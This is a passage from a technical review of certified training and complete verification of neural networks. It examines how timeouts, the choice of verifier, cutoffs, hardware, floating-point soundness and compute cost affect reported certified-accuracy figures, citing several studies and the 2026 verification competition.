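A loss of this kind can change a ranking if it affects some networks much more than others. At 1,000 seconds, the wide CNN7 for 2/255 already has more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one, and a shorter cutoff could easily widen the difference. Each front that Kaulen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet compares networks of a single architecture, so their result is weaker evidence for short cutoffs when the architectures differ.

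Longer cutoffs moved the fronts towards higher certified accuracy without changing their shape much, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend short cutoffs for finding good training settings and long ones for the final results reported in a paper. If computing time is scarce, they would shorten the cutoff before trying fewer training settings, because trying fewer settings harmed the fronts more.

### Leaving timeouts out of the statistics

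Some researchers exclude undecided inputs instead of counting them as failures. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies circuits, the parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They used α,β-CROWN to check whether a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output for every input near a small batch of examples, and limited branch and bound to 45 seconds per query. "For fairness", they calculated robustness rates only over the batches that the verifier settled.

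Excluding timeouts made little difference to the paper's main results. Timeouts made up about 1% of batches on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on a set of traffic-sign images, and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images for aircraft taxiing. On TaxiNet, circuits found by an ordinary sampling method had a robustness rate of 9.5%. With 100 batches, this implies that 9 of the 95 settled batches were robust, so the true rate was between 9% and 14%. Circuits found by the paper's own method, which uses the verifier during the search, had a rate of 100%, so the five undecided batches could not have affected the comparison.

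With more timeouts, exclusion can be seriously misleading. Take an invented network that is robust on exactly 50 of 100 images. A verifier proves 45 of them, refutes 20 of the other 50 and times out on the remaining 35. The possible ways of reporting this give very different figures:

- Counting timeouts as failures gives 45%.
- Excluding timeouts gives 45/65, or 69%.
- The bracket runs from 45% to 80%.

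Excluding timeouts overstates the true rate by 19 points because most of the undecided images are not robust. If the verifier ran longer and refuted ten more images, the rate would fall to 45/75, or 60%. A less thorough verifier therefore makes this network appear more robust, which cannot happen when timeouts count as failures.

Excluding timeouts can also make the robust rate too low. It amounts to assuming that undecided images are robust at the same rate as settled ones, but if attacks refute most non-robust images within seconds, the undecided images are mostly robust. In either case, the rate lies within the bracket, but it is an estimate and not a guarantee.

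For the two CNN7 networks at 2/255, excluding timeouts gives 70.69% for the standard version and 70.36% for the wide one. The 5.76-point gap in their certified accuracy shrinks to 0.33 points, even though the verifier's results have not changed.

### Reporting the undecided share

Reporting both the lower and upper bounds avoids any assumption about the undecided images. Tjeng and colleagues did so in 2017, using error rates instead of accuracies. For the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, they reported that between 49.84% and 50.20% of test images are misclassified or can be perturbed so that they are. The gap is only 0.36 points, so timeouts hardly matter for that network. They matter a great deal for the 500-ReLU network, where the gap is 16 points.

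*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the same practice for MNIST networks trained in several ways. For networks trained on linear-programming bounds, the exact solver finished in time, so the upper and lower bounds coincided. It timed out on normally and adversarially trained networks, and the gap between the bounds was especially large for some of the normally trained ones. Readers can therefore judge how well a network suits the verifier from the size of this gap, but not from certified accuracy alone.

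Other papers report each outcome separately. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) plots the shares of certified, falsified and unknown results for each of its five networks. The tables in *NNV3* (2026) give four counts and distinguish runs that ended without an answer from those that reached a 900-second limit. A longer limit could help with the timeouts, but a run that ended early without an answer may need a different method.

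Publishing the timeout share next to certified accuracy for mixed-loss networks would require no extra computation, since the verifier has to record which runs it stopped. Readers can calculate the brackets for those six networks only because the competition table includes the timeout share.

The competition ranks verifiers, not networks, so it treats undecided instances in yet another way. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. If the organisers caught every wrong guess, a tool would gain from guessing "robust" on undecided instances only if it were right more than 93.75% of the time. They can catch a wrong guess only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Troxell and colleagues point out that when no tool finds one, the competition treats the instance as robust, even if some of the tools timed out. This is the opposite of the convention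 for certified accuracy, and it relies on the tools being sound.

A verifier can also stop before the cutoff if it is unlikely to finish. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) predict timeouts during the run and record the abandoned instances as unknown. Their method cut running time by 64% on average and certified a comparable number of instances. Certified accuracy is still a valid lower limit, as with any early stop, but a mistaken prediction may make the verifier miss a counterexample and leave the upper limit too high. Kaulen, König and Hoos warn that stopping too many solvable instances could lead to wrong conclusions about a network's robustness.

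## What a certified-accuracy figure measures

A network's certified accuracy can rise without any change to its weights. A longer cutoff, a better verifier or a faster GPU may be enough, since each lets the verifier finish more proofs. The argument that a published figure describes more than the network goes as follows:

1. Whether a network is robust at an image depends only on the weights, the image and ε, so true robust accuracy is a property of the network on a given test set.
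2. A sound verifier proves robustness only where it exists, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.
3. The gap between the two consists of robust images that the verifier failed to prove. Its size depends on how tight the bounds are, how well the verifier chooses its splits, how long it may run and how much the hardware can compute in that time.
4. Certified accuracy therefore describes the network, the verifier, the cutoff and the hardware together.

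Write R for true robust accuracy and U for the share of test images that are robust but unproved. Then

certified accuracy = R − U

A higher figure can come from a more robust network, from a network that is easier to verify, or from more powerful verification.

### Valid guarantees and fair comparisons

A certified-accuracy figure from any sound verifier is a valid lower bound on the network's robust accuracy. If a verifier proves robustness on 64% of the test images, the network is robust on at least 64% of them. A buyer who requires at least 60% can accept the network without knowing which verifier was used or how much compute it needed.

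This is correct for a single network, but researchers use certified accuracy mainly to rank training methods, and two valid lower bounds do not show which of the true values is higher. Suppose that network F is robust on 70% of images and a short verification run proves 60%. Network G is robust on 66%, and a long run proves 64%. Both figures are valid, but G appears four points better when it is really four points worse. In general,

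C(F) − C(G) = [R(F) − R(G)] − [U(F) − U(G)]

where C is certified accuracy. Here the difference is 4 − (10 − 2) = −4. Using the same verifier, cutoff and hardware for both networks makes the comparison fairer, but U can still differ because some networks are harder to verify.

Certified accuracy can reasonably reward networks that are easy to verify, because unproved robustness is of little use to someone who needs a proof. But how easy a network is to verify depends on the verifier. Of CTBench's six certified-training methods, for example, MTL-IBP has the lowest certified accuracy under IBP and the highest under MN-BaB.

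### Verifiers, cutoffs and hardware in published results

The main recent comparisons used three different verifiers and several generations of GPU:

| Results | Verifier | Cutoff per image | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues, main results | OVAL | 1,800 s, with early stopping | mostly Titan V and Titan XP |
| De Palma and colleagues, networks tuned on held-out images | OVAL | 600 s | various Titan and RTX models |
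| Mao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | L4 |
| Mao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | RTX 2080 Ti |
| Kaulen and colleagues, CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s | H100 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, MNIST and other architectures | α,β-CROWN | 300 s | H100 |

The certified-accuracy figures originally published for SABR were computed with MN-BaB. According to Kaulen and colleagues, earlier work on certified training used either MN-BaB or OVAL for complete verification.

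A cutoff in seconds is a poor measure of how much computation an image received. An H100 can do several times as many operations per second as a Titan V, so 1,000 seconds on the newer GPU may allow more search than 1,800 seconds on the older one. The 1,800 seconds are also only a maximum, since verification can stop early. Because of memory limits, Kaulen and colleagues could process only half as many cases at once for the wide CNN7 as for the standard one, so the same cutoff may allow less search on the larger network.

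### How far verifiers disagree

The choice between two good branch-and-bound verifiers can affect certified accuracy very little. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At 2/255, both certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on 15. At 8/255, they disagreed on nine. Switching verifiers would therefore have changed certified accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points.

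Despite this agreement, some of the remaining images may be robust. The counts match CTBench's MTL-IBP network, on which no attack succeeded for 67.69% of images. If that is the network, about 320 of the 3,549 images had no known counterexample, but neither verifier proved them robust. The two verifiers rely on the same methods, so they may well fail on the same images.

Verifiers can differ more on networks that are hard to verify, as MN-BaB and β-CROWN did on the adversarially trained ResNet8-A. The largest differences are between complete and incomplete verifiers, which may rank networks differently.

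Kaulen and colleagues ranked the best networks from each training method with CROWN and with α,β-CROWN, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the correlation was at least 0.84 for every method. At 2/255, it was 0.67 for SABR and 0.33 for MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP result covers ten networks, and the three whose settings they list are within two points of each other in certified accuracy, so small changes could reorder them. Still, a CROWN ranking is a poor substitute for one from α,β-CROWN at 2/255.

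### Verifying the same weights again

Suppose a verifier checks a network on 10,000 images. It proves 6,300 robust, finds counterexamples for 3,100 and leaves 600 undecided. A much faster verifier, released a year later, checks the same weights with the same cutoff and hardware. It proves 6,500 robust, finds counterexamples for 3,150 and leaves 350 undecided.

Certified accuracy has risen from 63% to 65%, and the possible range for true robust accuracy has narrowed from 63–69% to 65–68.5%. This is real progress in verification, but the network is the same one as a year earlier, so its standard accuracy and true robust accuracy have not changed. The higher certified accuracy does not reflect any improvement in the training method.

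The new verifier could still lead to better networks, but only through retraining. The best α depends on the verifier, so researchers could put less weight on the bounds and perhaps gain standard accuracy.

A faster verifier can also change rankings, because it helps most on networks with many undecided images. A short cutoff hurts those networks most, and Kaulen and colleagues warn that the 300-second cutoff they used when comparing architectures may have favoured smaller networks.

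### Gains from training and gains from verification

A paper on a new training method usually compares its own network with a figure from an older paper. Write C₁ for certified accuracy under the older paper's verifier and cutoff, and C₂ for certified accuracy under the new paper's. The published gain then has two parts:

C₂(new) − C₁(old) = [C₂(new) − C₂(old)] + [C₂(old) − C₁(old)]

The first bracket compares two networks under the same conditions, so it measures the effect of training. The second compares two kinds of verification on the old network, as in the thought experiment. Separating the two requires running the new verifier on the old network.

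Mao and colleagues complain that researchers often skip this step because verification takes so much computation, and instead copy their rivals' published figures even though the verifiers and time limits differ. For CTBench, Mao and colleagues retrained all the methods in a single codebase and used one verifier. The table shows how this affected MTL-IBP's apparent lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last row gives the highest certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues later list for the same methods. Accuracies are percentages, and leads are in percentage points.

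| Source of figures | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP | Lead over IBP | Lead over CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | 52.85 | 53.97 | 63.24 | 10.39 | 9.27 |
| Mao and colleagues | 55.99 | 57.11 | 64.41 | 8.42 | 7.30 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 55.99 | 60.94 | 64.61 | 8.62 | 3.67 |

In CTBench, IBP and CROWN-IBP training each score 3.14 points above their earlier figures, partly because of stronger verification. Both earlier figures came from incomplete verifiers, whereas the MTL-IBP figure came from branch and bound. On CTBench's own networks, replacing CROWN-IBP bounds with MN-BaB adds about 1.4 points for IBP training and about 2.3 for CROWN-IBP training. If the original networks would have benefited similarly, verification accounts for roughly one and a half to two points of MTL-IBP's published lead.

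The lead over CROWN-IBP later narrowed for a different reason. The figures for IBP and MTL-IBP hardly changed between the last two rows, so replacing MN-BaB with α,β-CROWN probably made little difference. CROWN-IBP's gain of almost four points must come mostly from training. Kaulen and colleagues also tuned the weight on the clean loss, which they found important for this method, and did not use loss fusion, a shortcut that speeds up CROWN-IBP training.

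### What standardisation did and did not settle

MTL-IBP still outperformed IBP at 2/255 after standardisation. When Mao and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, certified accuracy averaged 64.00% (standard deviation 0.37 points) for MTL-IBP and 55.32% (0.68 points) for IBP.

The advantage in certified accuracy nearly disappears at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published lead was 0.47 points, but the three-seed averages differ by 0.24 points, which is about as much as results vary between seeds. On MNIST at radius 0.3, both methods average 93.82%.

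The order of some methods also changed. In the earlier papers, CROWN-IBP was 2.5 points behind SABR on TinyImageNet, but in CTBench it is about half a point ahead on average. This reversal is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because SABR was still poorly tuned, and using a common verifier doesn't correct for that. CTBench used λ = 0.4 and reached 20.96%, while De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with λ = 0.01 and stronger regularisation.

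Besides changing the verifier, Mao and colleagues corrected how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using statistics from each group of training images. They also searched for better regularisation settings. They consider it impossible to separate the effects of these changes properly, because the corrected code allows settings that could not be used before.

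CTBench gives one example, for IBP training on MNIST at 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the CTBench code, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%, so tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement in this case. The earlier papers reported the best of three seeds, whereas the main CTBench results use one fixed seed, so the comparison slightly favours the older figures.

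### Results on one test set

A certified-accuracy figure is a guarantee only for the images that the verifier checked. For new images of the same kind, it is an estimate. With 10,000 test images and a figure near 64%, the standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

or about half a percentage point. Comparing networks on the same images removes some of this error, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one method is better.

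Tuning on the test images can also make the estimate too high. De Palma and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both followed the field's usual practice of choosing training settings by their results on those images. Kaulen and colleagues then repeated their search with a fifth of the training images held out for validation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the networks tuned on the held-out images always had worse combinations of standard and certified accuracy on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

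A similar check by De Palma and colleagues found almost no difference. The CC-IBP network whose α they chose on held-out images reached 79.95% standard and 63.70% certified accuracy, compared with 80.09% and 63.78% for the network tuned on the test set. This check is the weaker of the two because they chose only α this way and kept the other settings from their earlier tuning. Every certificate is valid in either case, but expecting the same accuracy on new images may be too optimistic.

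### How much code a certificate depends on

All of this assumes that the verifier is sound, which is easier to check for IBP than for branch and bound. IBP can be written in a page of code, while a branch-and-bound verifier is a large program, and a mistake in any part that contributes to a proof could produce a false certificate.

For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, about a fifth of the certificates depend on the verifier's search code. The rest need only CROWN's bounds.

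### Rounding errors

A verifier can also be unsound without any ordinary programming mistake, because computers round numbers. The usual 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of operations then matters:

(1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 = 0

1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) = 1

If a verifier adds numbers in one order and the deployed network adds them in another, they can get different results. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) by building networks with numbers of very different sizes, and a complete verifier missed adversarial examples for these networks.

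A complete verifier can be wrong even about networks that were not designed to cause errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs to already trained networks at which a complete verifier's robustness claims were wrong. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results, so avoiding branch and bound does not remove the problem.

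In an ordinary network, each rounding error is tiny and can change the verdict only if a bound is very close to zero. Branch and bound may produce many such bounds, since it drops a case as soon as its lower bound becomes positive. A proof with hundreds of cases is valid only if the bound for every case is correct. This does not mean that rounding has invalidated many published certificates.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers describe the verifier, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors much smaller but does not by itself guarantee that the bounds are valid.

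Even if a verifier rounds carefully, its proof may not apply to the deployed network. Many verification algorithms treat a network as an exact mathematical function, but the deployed network rounds its results too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the competition's checks. Using a fixed software version made the results of those checks reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the decision boundary may still be valid in one program and invalid in another.

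### Testing verifiers for errors

False counterexamples are much easier to detect than false proofs, because anyone can run the network on the altered image. A late bug in Agate, one of the 2026 entries, made it submit invalid counterexamples, which the organisers' check could reject. A false proof of robustness can go unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* addresses this with networks deliberately trained to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. A verifier that declares such a network robust must be wrong, even if no other tool can refute it. The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers, and the 2026 competition included 60 problems from a version of it.

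Developers can also test the bounds. The ACT verifier runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds it has computed. A value outside them proves that the code has a bug, but code with a bug can still pass. Comparing independent verifiers can also miss errors. The close agreement between MN-BaB and OVAL makes a large error in just one of them unlikely, but both could rely on the same mistaken assumption about rounding.

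Some competition entries are not meant to be sound. SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, so the estimated range may be too narrow. Its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". A certified-accuracy figure based on such claims would not be a guaranteed lower bound on the network's robust accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of vibecheck, the second-placed tool, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If strong verifiers have become this quick to write, researchers can more easily check results with a second, independent program. But they may also have to rely on a lot of code that no person has read closely.

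### Proofs that a small program can check

Researchers can have the verifier output each proof and then check the proof with a much simpler program, so they don't have to trust the whole verifier. For the small network with margin 0.6 + relu(x) − relu(x + 0.5), the proof would consist of the split at x = −0.5, the inequality relu(x) ≥ 0 below the split, and the inequality relu(x) ≥ x above it.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality is valid for a ReLU and that the arithmetic is correct. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the inequalities, so a bug in the search could waste time but could not make the checker accept a false proof.

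Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). For each case, Marabou records multipliers that combine the network's linear constraints into a contradiction, which shows that the case contains no counterexample. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already compute similar numbers, namely the slopes and multipliers that determine the final bound.

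The difficulty is the size of the proofs. If a proof for one image on CNN7 had 500 final cases and recorded a slope for each of 7,900 unstable ReLUs in every case, it would contain about four million slopes. The checker would also have to process CNN7's more than ten million parameters once per case, and exact fractions grow longer with every layer. Careful rounding would make checking faster but the checker slightly more complicated. Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested their method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, while CNN7 has about 230,000 on CIFAR-10.

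## How verification cost limits network and dataset size

Most published results on certified training come from CNN7 and from images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Mao and colleagues took their main results from CNN7 alone, and neither they nor Kaulen and colleagues used a dataset larger than TinyImageNet. One reason for these limits is the time complete verification takes. That time also affects how small an α researchers try and which of their trained networks they verify completely, though these effects are harder to see in a results table.

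### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

ImageNet64 has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Because branch and bound takes so much computation, De Palma and colleagues ran it on this dataset only for networks with α of at least 0.05. The table gives their results from 2023–24 at radius 1/255, followed by the earlier results they cite. SortNet is an architecture designed to be robust. All figures are percentages.

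| Method | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 19.62 | 11.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 20.15 | 12.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| SortNet | 14.79 | 9.54 |
| CROWN-IBP | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| IBP | 15.96 | 6.13 |

The mixed losses beat every earlier result, but all three networks were trained with α = 0.05, the smallest value allowed. De Palma and colleagues suspect that smaller values would do better. Their results on TinyImageNet, which has the same image size and test radius, support this suspicion. They did not impose the limit there and chose α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues later raised MTL-IBP's standard accuracy on TinyImageNet from 37.56% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 26.09% to 30.67%. They name a smaller α and a larger training radius as the most important changes.

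The limit also favours Exp-IBP, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. At the same α, Exp-IBP's loss is never higher than MTL-IBP's. With an adversarial loss of 0.31 and a verified loss of 3.05, for example, α = 0.05 gives 0.45 for MTL-IBP and 0.35 for Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for the same effect, and its TinyImageNet value was 0.04, just below the limit. The other two methods had to use five times their TinyImageNet value. Much of Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 may come from the limit, since all three methods were within 0.3 points of each other in certified accuracy on TinyImageNet.

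A rough calculation shows why the verifier had a time limit. The MTL-IBP network classifies 20.15% of the images correctly, and CROWN or IBP certifies 10.87%. That leaves about 4,640 images for branch and bound, minus those that an attack refutes. With a cutoff of 1,800 seconds per image, checking them could take up to 2,320 GPU-hours, or eight days on the 12 GPUs available. The real figure was probably much lower, because the verifier stopped early on images it was unlikely to settle. But with a smaller α, the fast bounds would certify fewer images and leave more for branch and bound.

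The easiest way to reduce the total verification time is to verify fewer validation images. Verifying a random sample of 10,000 would take a fifth of the time, with a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points. Sampling would not reduce the time each hard image takes.

### Wider and deeper networks

Earlier research had found that a wide CNN7 has the best width and depth for certified training. Kaulen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by repeating their search for training settings on four architectures besides the standard CNN7, which has 230,000 ReLUs. CNN5 has two fewer layers than CNN7, and CNN9 has two more. The narrow CNN7 has half as many filters in each convolutional layer as the standard one, which gives it about 115,000 ReLUs, and the wide CNN7 has twice as many filters and about 460,000 ReLUs.

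To save time, they verified these networks with a 300-second cutoff, then combined the architectures into one Pareto front for each training method. The wide CNN7 did very well across the range, but smaller networks also appeared on the fronts. Standard CNN7s made up more than half of the SABR front, mostly at the end with high certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP front included three standard CNN7s and one CNN5, and the CROWN-IBP front also included one CNN5.

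Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn that the short cutoff may favour smaller models. The main results for the standard CNN7 used a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, so if the comparison reuses those results, it favours the standard CNN7 even more.

A wider network can classify more images correctly and still have lower verified accuracy, because it takes longer to verify. Doubling a convolutional layer's input and output channels quadruples the number of multiplications, so each case takes longer to bound. The wider network also has more ReLUs that may be unstable, so the verifier may need more splits.

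Suppose a verifier proves an image robust on the standard network in 100 seconds. On the wide network, each case takes four times as long and one extra level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so the proof takes 800 seconds. With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, the image counts as verified for both networks, but with a cutoff of 300 seconds it counts only for the standard one. Two more levels of splitting would raise the wide network's time to 3,200 seconds, which exceeds both cutoffs.

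The MTL-IBP networks that Ladner and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fit this explanation. The wide one has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy, because verification times out on more of its images. Training it with a larger α would probably reduce the timeouts, but would also lose some of the standard accuracy gained from the extra width.

Wider networks do not always take longer to verify, because the training settings also affect verification time. In the 300-second experiment, the selected wide networks took slightly less time per image than the narrow ones when trained with MTL-IBP, but about 50% more when trained with SABR.

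### Choosing networks with fast bounds

Tuning multiplies the cost, since researchers train many networks to find a few good ones. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks for each method and setting. Verifying all 300 MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 would take about 39,000 GPU-hours, or four and a half years on one GPU, if each took as long as the ones they did verify. They considered this infeasible and proceeded as follows:

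1. Train a network with the settings that the search algorithm proposes.
2. Estimate its certified accuracy with IBP, then run CROWN-IBP on the images that IBP could not certify, and CROWN on those still left.
3. Pass the estimate and the standard accuracy back to the search algorithm, which uses them to propose new settings.
4. At the end, keep the networks on the Pareto front according to these estimates.
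5. If there are more than five, group those with nearly identical results and run α,β-CROWN on one network from each group.

This procedure can reject a network that would have done better under complete verification. In CTBench, the SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 77.86% standard accuracy, and CROWN-IBP certifies 44.79% of images. The STAPS network scores lower on both, at 77.05% and 30.92%, so a search that relied on CROWN-IBP would discard it. But MN-BaB certifies 64.21% of images for the STAPS network and 63.61% for the SABR network, so a search that compared only these two using MN-BaB would keep both. The STAPS network's lead is small, and the search by Kaulen and colleagues uses the tighter CROWN bounds and compares networks trained by the same method, but the same error could still occur there.

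The search also excluded networks below a minimum accuracy, which at 2/255 was 60% standard and 40% certified. It again measured certified accuracy with the fast bounds, so it was most likely to exclude networks with small α values, on which CROWN certifies few inputs and branch and bound certifies many more. The search is therefore biased towards networks that need complete verification less.

The rank correlations between CROWN and α,β-CROWN roughly indicate how good the estimates are. The table lists all the correlations, with the number of selected networks in brackets.

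| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The mean of the twelve correlations is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as high overall. One of the twelve tells us nothing, because two networks can only be in the same order or the opposite one. The others also come from small samples. For n networks, the correlation is

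ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. With ten networks, swapping only the first and the last reduces ρ from 1 to 0.02.

At 2/255, the approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.4 to 0.8 for MTL-IBP and 0.1 to 0.9 for SABR. These intervals overlap too much to show that CROWN ranks SABR networks better than MTL-IBP networks. The interval for MTL-IBP at 8/255 is about 0.92 to 0.99, so the evidence for a difference between the two radii is much stronger.

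The search had selected all these networks using fast bounds. The correlation might be higher over all 300 networks, because a badly trained network does poorly under any verifier. But a correlation among only the selected networks can't show how many good ones the search rejected.

Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the check is incomplete and say that a complete one would be computationally infeasible. They argue that the estimates must capture the most important differences, because the search found networks that beat earlier results. These results show that the method works well, but it may have rejected even better networks.

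A smaller check looks feasible. Verifying 30 randomly chosen rejected networks on 1,000 images each, with a 100-second cutoff per image, would take about 60 GPU-hours if they took as long per image as the selected MTL-IBP networks. Rejected networks may be harder to verify, but even if every image ran to the cutoff, the total would be about 830 GPU-hours.

### Limits that faster verification would not remove

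Certified training lowers standard accuracy, and only part of that loss comes from the computation that verification requires. The table shows standard accuracy, in percent, for three kinds of training in CTBench. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between the MTL-IBP network's adversarial and certified accuracy, which is the most a perfect verifier could add to its certified accuracy.

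| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training | PGD | MTL-IBP | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 78.82 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 54.28 | 0.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 35.97 | 0.76 |

A perfect verifier would change little for these MTL-IBP networks, but it would matter much more for the networks researchers train next. If verifiers could handle PGD-trained networks, nobody would need the bound-based part of the loss, and standard accuracy on TinyImageNet could rise by almost 11 points. The PGD network there also has 33.16% adversarial accuracy, compared with 27.73% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP. The drop in standard accuracy from ordinary to PGD training would remain, because robustness itself causes it.

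At a perturbation radius of 8/255, robust training is the main obstacle to higher certified accuracy. The PGD network's adversarial accuracy is 35.93%, barely above the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method, reaches 42.48% adversarial accuracy, and no verifier could certify more than that for that network.

Loose bounds during training also limit network size. According to Mao and colleagues, IBP's error grows exponentially with network depth, which makes very deep networks hard to train with it. Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks because the loss becomes less smooth, sometimes discontinuous, and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Because these problems arise during training, a faster verifier used afterward would not solve them.

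Training time matters more as datasets grow. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues spent about 5,400 GPU-hours tuning the four methods and 1,700 on complete verification. ImageNet64 has nearly 13 times as many training images, though De Palma and colleagues trained for half as many epochs on it. If training time grows in proportion to the number of images processed, tuning MTL-IBP alone would take about 10,000 GPU-hours on ImageNet64, which is a serious obstacle even if verification takes no time.

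Branch and bound is complete only for piecewise-linear networks. Transformers, which underlie most current language models and many image models, multiply computed values together in their attention layers, so fixing the sign of every ReLU's input does not make them linear. α,β-CROWN can handle them, but its search may never finish.

The 2026 verification competition includes two vision transformers for CIFAR-10. Ladner and colleagues explain that the α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two-layer model has a standard accuracy of 59.78%, and the three-layer model has 62.21%. The three-layer model was trained mainly with PGD, plus an IBP loss with a weight of 0.01, so researchers have already tried a mixed loss on a transformer.

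### The largest networks that verifiers have handled

A verifier can succeed on a network far larger than CNN7 if the property is easy enough. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG16, which classifies full-size ImageNet photographs. It has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs, roughly 59 times as many ReLUs as CNN7 has on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN settled on VGG16 and some smaller networks.

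| Networks | Dataset | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 18 | 18 |
| Two residual networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 |
| Residual network with 17 convolutional layers | TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 |
| Standard and wide CNN7s trained with MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 60 | 38 |

These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of each benchmark chose the problems differently. Some VGG16 problems change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. The residual-network benchmarks mostly leave out images that CROWN can verify without splitting. The CNN7 benchmark deliberately includes 18 images on which α,β-CROWN had timed out at 1,000 seconds.

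Still, the VGG16 result shows that the number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify, since a small enough change to the input leaves most of them stable. Mao and colleagues write that the complexity of leading verifiers grows exponentially with network size, but this is the worst case.

Success on 18 selected problems is also weak evidence that anyone could measure VGG16's certified accuracy on a whole test set. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained ImageNet network that withstood attacks on 57.70% of images at a radius of 4/255. Their own best certified result is 13.30%, for much smaller images and a radius of 1/255.

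### Who can afford these evaluations

The GPU-hours that Kaulen and colleagues list for their main experiments and the additional architectures and datasets add up to about 24,700, just over half of them for complete verification. One H100 would need nearly three years to run all of this. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, it would cost about $60,000, which is small for a large AI company but a lot for most university groups. A publicly funded German computing centre provided the hardware.

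Kaulen and colleagues worry that fair comparisons may become possible only for groups with access to large computing facilities. Researchers with less computing power may have to rely on published figures or try fewer training settings, and both make comparisons less reliable.

Ladner and colleagues report that running every tool in the competition on rented Amazon servers is also expensive, and two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computation in 2026. The organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test tools on their own machines first. They also require the time limits in each benchmark to total no more than six hours per tool. At the 1,000 seconds per image that researchers often allow when measuring certified accuracy, a benchmark could contain only 21 images.

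## Whether to keep relying on complete verifiers

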